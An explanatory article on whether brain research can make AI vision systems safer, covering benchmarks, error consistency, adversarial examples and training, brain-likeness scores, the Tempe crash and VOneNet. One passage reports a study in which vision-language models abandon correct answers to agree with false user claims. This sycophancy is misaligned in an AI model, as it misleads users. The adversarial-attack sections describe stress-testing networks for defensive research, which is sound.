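# Can neuroscience help make AI systems with human-level perception safe?

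## Human-level perception, safe behaviour and how brains and networks see

AI safety is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence useful to people without letting it harm them. Most of its methods come from computer science, but some researchers look to the brain. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that people are the only agents known to have general intelligence, and that they can cooperate and cope with situations far from anything in their past. These abilities depend on the brain's structure and how it learns, so if neuroscientists could work out which features matter, engineers might be able to copy them.

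Many of the most concrete proposals concern vision. Neuroscientists have studied the visual system closely, and image-recognition networks have a weakness that people seem not to share. A change too faint for people to notice can make a network label a chihuahua as a microwave. Yet AI systems now match or beat people on many visual tests. Whether brain research can still help them depends partly on what "human-level perception" means.

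### Three senses of human-level perception

"Human-level perception" can mean that a system gets as many answers right as people do, that it gets the same ones wrong, or that its accuracy holds up as well as people's when the images are unfamiliar. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Results on accuracy in late 2026 are uneven. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five rival models on 55 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and compared the models' scores with human scores where a benchmark came with one.

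| Task | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with images | 78.7 | 92.5 |
| Documents and charts | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| Reading text in images | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D and across several views | 94.1 | 89.6 |
| Counting objects | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Visual recognition | 98.9 | 77.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 82.0 | 23.8 |

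Rasheed and colleagues favoured hard benchmarks, so a score of 77.0 in the lower rows does not mean that the model misnames a quarter of ordinary photographs. The human scores in those rows come from separate studies, each with its own participants.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions that people find easy and models find hard. They kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly, and they dropped questions that models already answered well. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, solving 65.6% within three tries. On counting it scored 27.5%, far below the 82.7 in the table, though much of that difference probably comes from how the questions were selected. The benchmark is good evidence that simple failures still exist, but not of how common they are.

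The gap is also wide on questions about what a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), people answered 93.1% of 522 such questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6%. The paper attributes 53% of all the tested models' failures to perception, such as missing a visual cue, and only 5% to faulty logic. Scores are changing quickly, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, got 30.0% on the same questions. Older results are therefore a weak guide to current systems. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting tangled loops and GPT-5.5 got 10.6%, but that test predates GPT-6 Astra.

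Equal accuracy leaves open whether people and models stumble over the same images. Researchers measure this with error consistency, usually written κ (kappa):

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two observers agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance. If two observers each get 90% of images right and their mistakes are unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance.

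Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, used this measure on silhouettes, which an observer can recognise only by shape. Of 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of those 34 matched the error consistency between people, and the other 30 typically reached about 78% of it. The test has just 80 images and ten human observers, so the exact count of four is uncertain, but the results clearly show that models can be more accurate than people without making human-like errors. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found the same pattern in an older generation of models, none of which came near the level of agreement between people on distorted images.

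Xu and colleagues also argue that human-like errors matter because they make a system more predictable, so a person supervising it has a better idea of when to step in. An accurate system can still be unpredictable. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares 19 models with 1,667 adults at telling real faces from generated ones. In June 2026 the best models matched people in their twenties and thirties. But changing the practice images reversed about a quarter of the models' verdicts, some models favoured one answer to a degree never seen in people, and the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

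Testing how models perform under unfamiliar conditions has become harder. Researchers used to add blur or noise to photographs, but the huge image collections now used for training already contain many blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The best model roughly matched the best of 19 human observers on three of the distortions and did far better on the other three. Error consistency between models and people still ranged only from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use cues people ignore, probably including the background.

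Results are worse when the viewpoint changes. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether an observer can pick out a scene from among several candidates. A person scored 100% when the viewpoint stayed the same and 82% when it rotated by 45 degrees or more. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 90% to 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing. So calling a model "robust to unfamiliar conditions" means little without specifying the conditions.

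### The ventral stream and the vision network

People and other primates recognise objects mainly with the ventral stream, a chain of areas that runs from the back of the brain forward into the temporal lobe. Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex at primary visual cortex, or V1, where each cell responds to a particular pattern in a small patch of the visual field, such as an edge at a certain angle. The signals then pass through intermediate areas, including V2 and V4, to inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Along the way, cells respond to progressively larger patches and more complicated shapes. The combined activity of many IT cells distinguishes one object from another, even when the objects change position or size.

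A convolutional network has a similar layout. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* points out that its design mimics the processing stages of the visual system. The network applies small filters across the whole image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and so on up to a final layer that gives each category a score. Training sets the filters, starting from random values and adjusting them until the scores fit the labels on the training images.

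A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer then updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the others. Distant parts of the image can therefore interact from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network starts with small neighbourhoods, as V1 does.

Researchers call the pattern of activity by which a brain area or a network layer encodes an input a "representation". They can show the same picture to an animal and to a network, record both patterns and compare them to produce scores of "brain-likeness". The parallel is loose, because areas of the ventral stream also send signals backwards, while a standard convolutional network runs once from input to output. The biological side is also only partly understood. Mineault and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that neuroscientists still do not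 know what 85% of V1 is doing.

### Robustness, specification and assurance

Mineault and colleagues sorted the ways neuroscience might help using a three-part framework that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means behaving correctly when inputs are altered, degraded or unfamiliar. It includes failing gracefully and having some measure of uncertainty. Specification means defining what a system should do so that it does what people mean, which may differ from what they literally asked for. A system with a flawed specification can score highly on its designers' chosen measure and still not serve the intended purpose. Assurance means checking that a system works as intended, by inspection, testing or monitoring.

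A self-driving car that fails to detect a stop sign under snow lacks robustness. One that tailgates because its designers rewarded only short journey times has a bad specification. A regulator would want assurance before letting either car onto the road. Work on perception is mostly relevant to robustness, though Mineault and colleagues also hope that fine-tuning AI systems on brain data will help with specification, and that neuroscience methods for studying neural activity will help with assurance.

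### Adversarial examples

The chihuahua that becomes a microwave is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a network misclassifies it. In the usual formal version, the attacker looks for the worst change within a size limit. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker then solves

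$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change, and the condition under the "max" means that no single input value may move by more than $\varepsilon$.

It seems odd that a change nobody can see should matter, but many tiny changes add up. A common image size for networks is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose that the inputs run from 0 to 1, and that a simple linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. An attacker can move every input by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and choose the direction of each step to match the sign of its weight. Every step then pushes the sum the same way. With an average weight size of 0.01, the total shift is

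$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the unit's output is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a dog, a shift of 5.9 is enough to lower the probability from 95% to 5%. Random noise of the same size barely changes the output, because the steps mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01, random steps typically shift the output by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. Over changes this small, a deep network often behaves roughly like a linear unit, so a deliberate search can find changes that ordinary noise almost never produces.

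The arithmetic explains how small changes can have large effects, but not why a network relies on such fragile patterns. Mineault and colleagues favour an explanation based on robust and non-robust features. Both kinds help predict the label on familiar images, but a non-robust feature stops predicting the label after a slight change to the image. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, and non-robust features are far more numerous, so a network learns many of them.

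The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

For each training image, the program searches for a damaging change and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. The search usually takes several passes through the network, so each training step takes more computation. This training also prepares the network mainly for the kind and size of change that the search allowed. Mineault and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most robust networks on two collections of tiny images had taken about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and still lagged behind people. Experiments have to test how far people are immune to such changes.

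### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

Good perception does not determine what a system will do, and a fatal crash shows how much else can affect its actions. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a record of the seconds before the crash.

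The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds, the software switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

This instability led to disaster because of how the rest of the software used the labels. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions, so it lost track of which way she was moving. It treated anything labelled "other" as standing still. For most of the approach, it therefore predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

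By then the car could no longer stop in time within the braking limit that Uber had set. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so in any emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, if a crash was unavoidable, the software would not brake hard just to soften it. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It was still going about 39 miles per hour when it hit her. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber had switched that off during self-driving tests.

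The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact with 3.9 seconds to go, and a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres within Uber's own braking limits. The NTSB said the probable cause was that the human operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when a crash is unavoidable, neither of which requires better classification.

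Still, perception was part of the problem. If the software had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her movement that she was crossing. And the one-second delay existed only because the engineers did not trust the system's alarms.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for turning to neuroscience has four premises:

1. Human perception fails less often than that of AI systems, or fails more predictably.
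2. Identifiable properties of the brain explain this.
3. Engineers can transfer those properties to AI systems.
4. A system that has those properties behaves more safely.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and different evidence bears on each. The premise that people fail less often and more predictably makes two claims, and someone could accept either without the other. The first is about accuracy, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The second is closer to what error consistency measures.

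To trace the advantage to the brain's wiring, researchers have to separate its effects from those of other differences between people and networks, such as people's years of looking at a moving world. Mineault and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to evolution, which they think selected brains that generalise well in real environments. They point out that people also wage war and hold biases, so they want engineers to copy only particular useful properties.

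The last premise links perception to behaviour. In a car like the one in Tempe, a steadier classifier makes a difference only if the tracking and braking software responds to its output.

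## Ranking networks by how closely they resemble the brain

The simplest way to use neuroscience would be to choose among the hundreds of vision networks engineers already have. If the networks whose activity most resembles the brain's also behave most like people, a company could test each one against brain recordings and deploy the top scorer. For this to work, the score must measure a real resemblance, and that resemblance must correlate with safe behaviour.

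### Brain-Score

The best-known ranking is Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that anyone can submit a network to. Its software tests each network on private data from dozens of experiments, as Linsley, Feng and Serre explain in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025).

Its main recordings of V4 and IT come from macaque monkeys. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025), which reused data from two of the monkeys, describes the set-up. The monkeys looked at 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories, such as faces, chairs and planes, against natural backgrounds. The experimenters averaged each cell's response over 50 viewings of a picture, because a cell responds a little differently each time.

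In 2019 the overall score was the mean of four numbers, according to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019): how well a network predicted activity in V4, how well it predicted activity in IT, how closely its choices matched people's, and how well it predicted when IT activity reveals an object's category. The set of tests then grew. A competition described in *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) used 33 tests, covering V1, V2, V4, IT and human behaviour. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, used 106, including "engineering" tests of accuracy on distorted or unusual images.

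The behavioural tests compare what people and networks find difficult. People look at a picture and report which object it shows. Researchers convert the answers into d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well an observer tells an object from the alternatives:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Someone who answers "dog" for 84% of dogs and for 16% of other objects has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. Researchers calculate d′ for the network in the same way and then compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values. A correlation of 1 means that plotting one set against the other gives a straight upward line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. A network therefore scores well if it tends to be less accurate in the cases where people are less accurate.

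Averaging such different tests can mislead. Suppose network A scores 0.50 on the neural tests and 0.30 on the behavioural ones, while network B scores 0.45 and 0.70. B has a much higher average, although A fits the brain better. If networks differ more on behaviour than on neural fit, behavioural scores largely determine the ranking. Hoak and colleagues cite earlier work that found this problem in Brain-Score's overall average, so they analysed neural, behavioural and engineering scores separately.

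### Measuring the resemblance

**Neural predictivity** is the most common measure of neural fit. Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network. They record how strongly each cell responds, typically between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appears, and they record the activity of every unit in one layer of the network. Let $X$ be the table of network activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the matching table for the recorded cells. Using some of the images, they look for weights $W$ that turn one table into the other:

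$$\min_W \; \|Y - XW\|^2 + \alpha \|W\|^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise. This method is called ridge regression. Brain-Score usually reduces $X$ to a small number of dimensions before fitting, instead of penalising large weights. The researchers then apply the weights to images left out of the fit and correlate the predicted responses with the real ones. The layer's score is the median correlation across cells.

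The fitted weights are necessary because nobody knows which unit should correspond to which cell. They also let a network score well despite having features that no brain uses. If a layer contains everything needed to predict the recorded cells, along with thousands of these features, the regression can give the extra ones weights near zero and still predict well. The extra features may include the non-robust ones that adversarial examples exploit, so a network could have a high neural score and still be easy to fool.

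**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) avoids fitted weights. It compares which images a brain treats as similar with which images a network treats as similar. Suppose that four cells fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

| Image | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Car | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The dissimilarity of two images is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between their rows. Every row averages 10. Subtracting 10 leaves (5, 5, −5, −5) for the dog and (7, 1, −1, −7) for the cat. The products of matching entries add up to 80, and the squares in each row add up to 100, so the correlation is 80/100 = 0.8 and the dissimilarity is 0.2. The other pairs complete the matrix:

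| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Cat** | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| **Car** | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 |

Researchers build the same kind of matrix for the network and correlate the entries above its diagonal with those in the brain's matrix. If the network's dissimilarities are 0.4 for dog and cat, 0.9 for dog and car, and 1.1 for cat and car, its RSA score is 0.99. A network that grouped the dog with the car, with values of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9, would score −0.40. Real studies use far more pairs. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 102 video clips, which make 5,151 pairs.

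**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) also needs no fitting. After subtracting each unit's and each cell's average response, its simplest version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The top line adds up how strongly every unit varies together with every cell, and the bottom line scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

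The same network can score very differently depending on the measure. Suppose we record a single cell and compare it with a network of two units, one that copies the cell exactly and another that has three times the standard deviation and responds to something that doesn't affect the cell. Regression gives a perfect score of 1, because the first unit is enough to predict the cell. CKA gives $1/\sqrt{1 + 9^2} \approx 0.11$, because most of the network's activity is unrelated to the cell.

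Recordings contain noise, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1 with them. The best score any model could reach is called the **noise ceiling**. Researchers estimate it by checking how well repeated measurements agree. If a second, equally long recording of a cell would correlate with the original at 0.64, a model that predicted the cell's true response exactly would score √0.64 = 0.8. A raw score of 0.5 would then be 0.5/0.8, or about 63% of the ceiling.

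Behavioural data have a ceiling too. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) uses an experiment in which 30 people looked at the same 1,000 sets of three pictures and picked the odd one out. Each person's answer matched the majority of the other 29 only 67.8% of the time, so a model with 67% accuracy on that task would be almost as good as possible.

### Do high scores go with safe behaviour?

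Hoak and colleagues ran the largest test of whether brain-like networks resist adversarial examples. They started with the 434 models that had Brain-Score results, but only 197 were publicly available, and 72 of those would not load or did not suit the test. They also dropped seven networks with a built-in model of V1 because the attack software could not run properly on them, which left 118 networks.

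They attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and allowed changes of at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. These limits are smaller than usual because larger ones would have driven many networks close to zero accuracy, making those networks impossible to compare.

Average neural scores explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Behavioural scores explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relationship with robustness under the stronger ones. Engineering scores, which came from an ordinary set of hard image tests, explained the most, at up to 27%.

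Explaining 13% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the more brain-like of two randomly chosen networks would also be the more robust one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That advantage is small, and a developer can find out which network is more robust by attacking both directly.

Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the average scores did. The strongest links came from tests of V1 and V2 responses to texture patterns, and from tests using images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks that classified these images by shape tended to resist attacks. On many behavioural tests, however, networks that matched human behaviour better tended to be easier to fool under medium and strong attacks. The 106 tests and three attack strengths give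 318 correlations, so a few would look strong by chance. But several of the best predictors concern shape and texture, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation.

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked at a different kind of failure called sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to drop a correct answer to agree with the user. The researchers tested 12 vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. They measured how well each model's image-processing part predicted brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Then they gave each model 6,400 false claims about pictures, such as that a clearly visible dog was not there. If the model disagreed, they pushed harder in a second message.

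Sycophancy ranged from 3.7% to 99.5%. Models that better predicted early visual cortex, the areas from V1 to V4, tended to give in less, with a correlation of −0.441. Shah and colleagues call this a reliable relationship, but the evidence is weak:

- When they shuffled the sycophancy rates at random, 7.1% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least that strong, which misses the usual 5% threshold.
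- The correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out. But each of these 12 calculations reuses 11 of the same 12 models, so they are far from independent confirmations.
- The overall brain score had no significant relationship with sycophancy (r = −0.255, p = 0.424).
- Of 30 pairings of a brain region with a type of false claim, only one was significant, and it did not survive a correction for the number of tests.

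Individual models also fit the pattern poorly. Qwen2-VL-2B had the best match to early visual cortex but gave in 73.1% of the time, while its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, matched slightly less well and gave in 8.5% of the time. Three models agreed with exactly 80.7% of the claims in the first message, which may reflect how they handled the "agree or disagree" format more than the visual input.

A correlation across models can help someone choose between them even when nobody knows its cause. It cannot show that making a network more brain-like would make it safer, because something else, such as better training images, could improve both brain-likeness and safety. The models in these collections also often share designs and training data, so 118 networks provide less evidence than 118 independent ones would. To test for causation, researchers would have to change how brain-like a network is,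 keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether its behaviour improves. Shah and colleagues propose such an experiment for sycophancy.

### Different networks, similar scores

Choosing a network by its score also requires the candidates' scores to differ enough to tell them apart. In *System identification of neural systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) compared networks with very different designs on Brain-Score recordings. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. V1 was the only area where scores varied more, and the three best networks there were designed to imitate it.

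Changing a single network's weights can shift its IT score about as much as switching to a different architecture. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started with the network at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard. They repeatedly made small changes to its weights, chosen to leave its outputs almost unchanged, and corrected any drift in the outputs after each step. By steering these steps, they could lower the IT score to 0.618 or raise it to 0.719, while the network's top answer stayed the same on at least 94% of images. That is a range of 0.101, compared with 0.074 across seven different architectures.

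Part of that shift was specific to the images and cells that guided the search. On new images and cells, the range was 0.039, which is about half the spread between architectures and still large enough to reorder a leaderboard. Two networks that give nearly the same answers can therefore rank quite differently, depending on the weights they happened to end training with. Their answers might still differ on unfamiliar inputs. In a separate experiment with small memory networks, Huang and colleagues found that versions with matching outputs could differ in how well they recovered from disturbances.

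Höfling and colleagues found the same crowding among top models when they used human brains for the comparison. They compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. For most brain regions, several models with little in common scored within the best model's margin of uncertainty, so the study counted them as equivalent to it. One of the top models had learned to predict missing parts of videos, another to match pictures with captions, and another to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions.

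### One brain as the standard for another

If many models tie at the top, they may all be poor imitations of the brain, or all about as close to it as anything gets. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell. Alan Turing suggested judging a machine by whether its behaviour can be distinguished from a person's. The NeuroAI version also tests whether the model's internal activity differs from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's.

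Let $X_i$ be the recordings from animal $i$, $X_m$ the activity of the model, and $\mathcal{M}$ any chosen measure of distance. The test compares two sets of numbers:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

The model passes if its distances are not systematically larger and a statistical test finds no difference between the sets. For a model of a whole animal, behaviour must also pass.

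This standard is usually easier to reach than the noise ceiling, because individual brains differ. Feather and colleagues report that models of monkey IT reach about 90% of the agreement between animals on a common set of recordings, while models of an area in the monkey's frontal cortex fall far short. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers have nearly exhausted the classic object-recognition recordings and need harder ones.

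Small samples make the test too easy to pass. With two monkeys there are only two brain-to-brain values, one for each direction of prediction, and two model-to-brain values. Four numbers can be divided into two pairs in six ways, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance one time in six, and a standard permutation test could never detect a difference at the 5% level. The rule about systematically larger distances helps, but it depends on the same few numbers.

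How closely a network seems to resemble the brain also depends on the measure. In Höfling and colleagues' study, the best models matched or beat the brain-to-brain level in almost every region under regression, but showed no similar sign of having reached the limit under RSA. The study then added a stricter condition. Activity in one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well and other regions to varying degrees, and this profile is much the same from person to person. A network layer that resembled V1 should show that profile too. No model matched people's profiles as closely as they matched each other, and the video model family that led the ordinary ranking did badly for most regions.

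### When flexible fitting picks the wrong model

Avitan and Golan tested whether the usual method can identify the right model when the right one is known. They fitted each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices, then used one of the networks to generate artificial "human" answers with as much randomness as real people show. They then compared how well all 20 networks predicted those answers. If the method works, the network that generated the answers should predict them best.

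With a few thousand training answers, the true source won less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, a typical size for such an experiment, it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80% of the time. The errors also favored one network, a version of OpenAI's image-and-caption model CLIP, which repeatedly beat the true source.

The main cause was the fitting, which let each network remix its features with a full table of weights (a million adjustable numbers for a layer of 1,000 units). This pulled all the networks' representations towards the same human-like pattern and erased much of what distinguished them. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but made all the networks worse at predicting people.

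The test used choices rather than brain recordings, so the error rate for neural data is unknown. Avitan and Golan describe earlier tests in which another network, with no noise added, stood in for the brain. Regression identified most of the networks correctly in those tests, but real recordings are much noisier. The candidates also never include the real brain, so the top-ranked model could be the best of 20 wrong ones. Choosing images on which the models disagree would distinguish them better.

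### Comparing decisions instead of activity

Regression and RSA use all of a network's recorded activity, including parts that have no bearing on which object it recognises. Qian and colleagues focused on the activity that matters for the choice. For a pair of categories, such as cars and boats, they found the direction in a monkey's brain activity that best separates the two. Each picture has a position along this direction, from clearly a car to clearly a boat. They did the same for a network, then correlated the two sets of positions within each category. This correlation, corrected for noise, is called the decision variable correlation. It is high if the cars positioned closest to the boats in the monkey's brain activity are also closest to the boats in the network's activity.

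The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. Forty-three networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys. The more accurate networks tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. Thirteen networks trained on larger datasets averaged 0.24.

These results come from 100 recorded cells in each of two animals, so the 0.57 is uncertain. The method avoids a weakness of error consistency (κ): κ drops when two observers differ in accuracy. If one observer is 20 percentage points more accurate than the other, κ cannot exceed about 0.62, even if they choose for the same reasons. Some of the low κ values between people and older networks may therefore reflect a gap in accuracy.

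Whether attack-resistant networks count as more brain-like depends on the measure, which matters for safety. Qian and colleagues tested nine adversarially trained networks. These were very similar to one another, at 0.69, but no closer to the monkeys than ordinary networks, at 0.27. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compares four ways of training the same convolutional design, measuring how much of a brain region's structure each network recovers, and the attack-resistant version ranked first. Selecting networks for brain-likeness would therefore favor attack-resistant ones under the second measure but not the first.

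### Does good prediction show a shared mechanism?

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object more generally that predicting brain responses does not show that a network works as the brain does. In most collections of images, many properties vary together. If planes usually appear against the sky, a network that detects sky can predict the responses of a cell that responds to planes, but it will fail on a picture of a plane in a hangar.

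To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change one property and hold the others fixed. Psychologists have run experiments like this for decades, and Bowers and colleagues argue that networks reproduce almost none of the results. They want researchers to test models on these experiments instead of competing for the highest prediction score.

The objection matters for safety because a developer who wants to know how a system will behave in untested conditions needs a reason to expect it to keep behaving as a person would. A shared mechanism would provide that reason, but a high score on familiar pictures does not. A developer who only wants to predict brain activity doesn't need a shared mechanism.

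One reply is that critics can mistake part of what the brain does for a flaw in the model. Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that networks predict IT largely through their processing of backgrounds. Feather and colleagues answer that IT itself represents much more than an object's category, so a good model of IT should too. Comparing one animal's brain with another's would show how much of this they share. Feather and colleagues also point out that their test works with any measure, including one based on controlled experiments. Their reply answers the charge about backgrounds but not the main argument, since most published scores do not come from controlled experiments.

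Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins offer a more ambitious defence, which they call the contravariance principle. They argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so a network and a brain that both solve a hard enough task probably solve it in similar ways. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for this and some against. They trained 75 small networks to sort images into between 7 and 100 categories. Fewer changes to the weights left a network's answers intact when it had more categories to learn, as the principle predicts, but more did when it had more units. Today's networks face harder tasks than older ones did, but they are also far larger, so these two effects oppose each other.

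### Has better AI moved away from the brain?

For several years after 2013, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted brain activity better. Linsley and colleagues argue that this trend has stopped, and in places reversed. If it had continued, ordinary engineering would have produced brain-like vision as a by-product.

On Brain-Score, networks' fit to IT rose with their accuracy on ImageNet until accuracy reached about 70%, then declined. At the peak, the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the cells' responses. Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of publicly available networks on other recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes. About 30% of the networks recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better than people. The fit again rose and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate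 than people, matched IT no better than a small 2019 network designed for mobile phones.

A comparison with people gave a similar result. Participants marked the parts of each picture that they thought mattered for recognising the object, and the researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each network. An adversarially trained network matched the marks best. More accurate networks matched less well, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

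However, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Alignment between Brains and AI* that more accurate vision models resembled the brain more, with a correlation of 0.53 that held for both small and very large models. The two findings are partly compatible. A correlation across all models can be positive because weak networks fit the brain badly, even if the fit levels off or drops among the strongest. Linsley and colleagues also drew their Brain-Score trend through the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy rather than all networks. But if large models keep improving on a broad range of brain data, as Shen and colleagues report, the decline that Linsley and colleagues found may be specific to certain recordings and measures.

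The evidence for a plateau is stronger than the evidence for a general decline. Qian and colleagues found a decline with a different measure, but they used the same kind of monkey recordings as Brain-Score. Linsley and colleagues do not rule out human-like vision in networks, since training a network to rely on the image regions that people mark improved its fit to IT. They blame training on internet photographs and recommend using data closer to what animals see. Video models ranked high in Höfling and colleagues' study, which fits that advice, but they did poorly on the stricter test of how brain regions relate to one another.

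## Building a model of primary visual cortex into a network

Researchers can test whether brain-likeness itself makes a network more robust by building part of the brain's design into one. The best-known attempt is VOneNet, an image-recognition network whose first stage is a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1). Dapello, Marques and colleagues built it after noticing a correlation (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, 2020).

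### The correlation behind the design

The researchers measured how well each of 30 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet predicted the responses of 102 cells in macaque V1 to 450 images of natural textures and noise patterns. They used the regression method behind most neural predictivity scores. They then attacked each network with very small changes to its input. One of the three attacks changed no input value by more than 1/1020 of its range, a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

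Networks that predicted V1 better kept more of their accuracy under attack, with a correlation of 0.85. Three of the 30 networks had gone through adversarial training and scored highest on both measures. Without those three, the correlation was 0.73. Across all 30, it was still 0.82 when the attacks were four times as strong.

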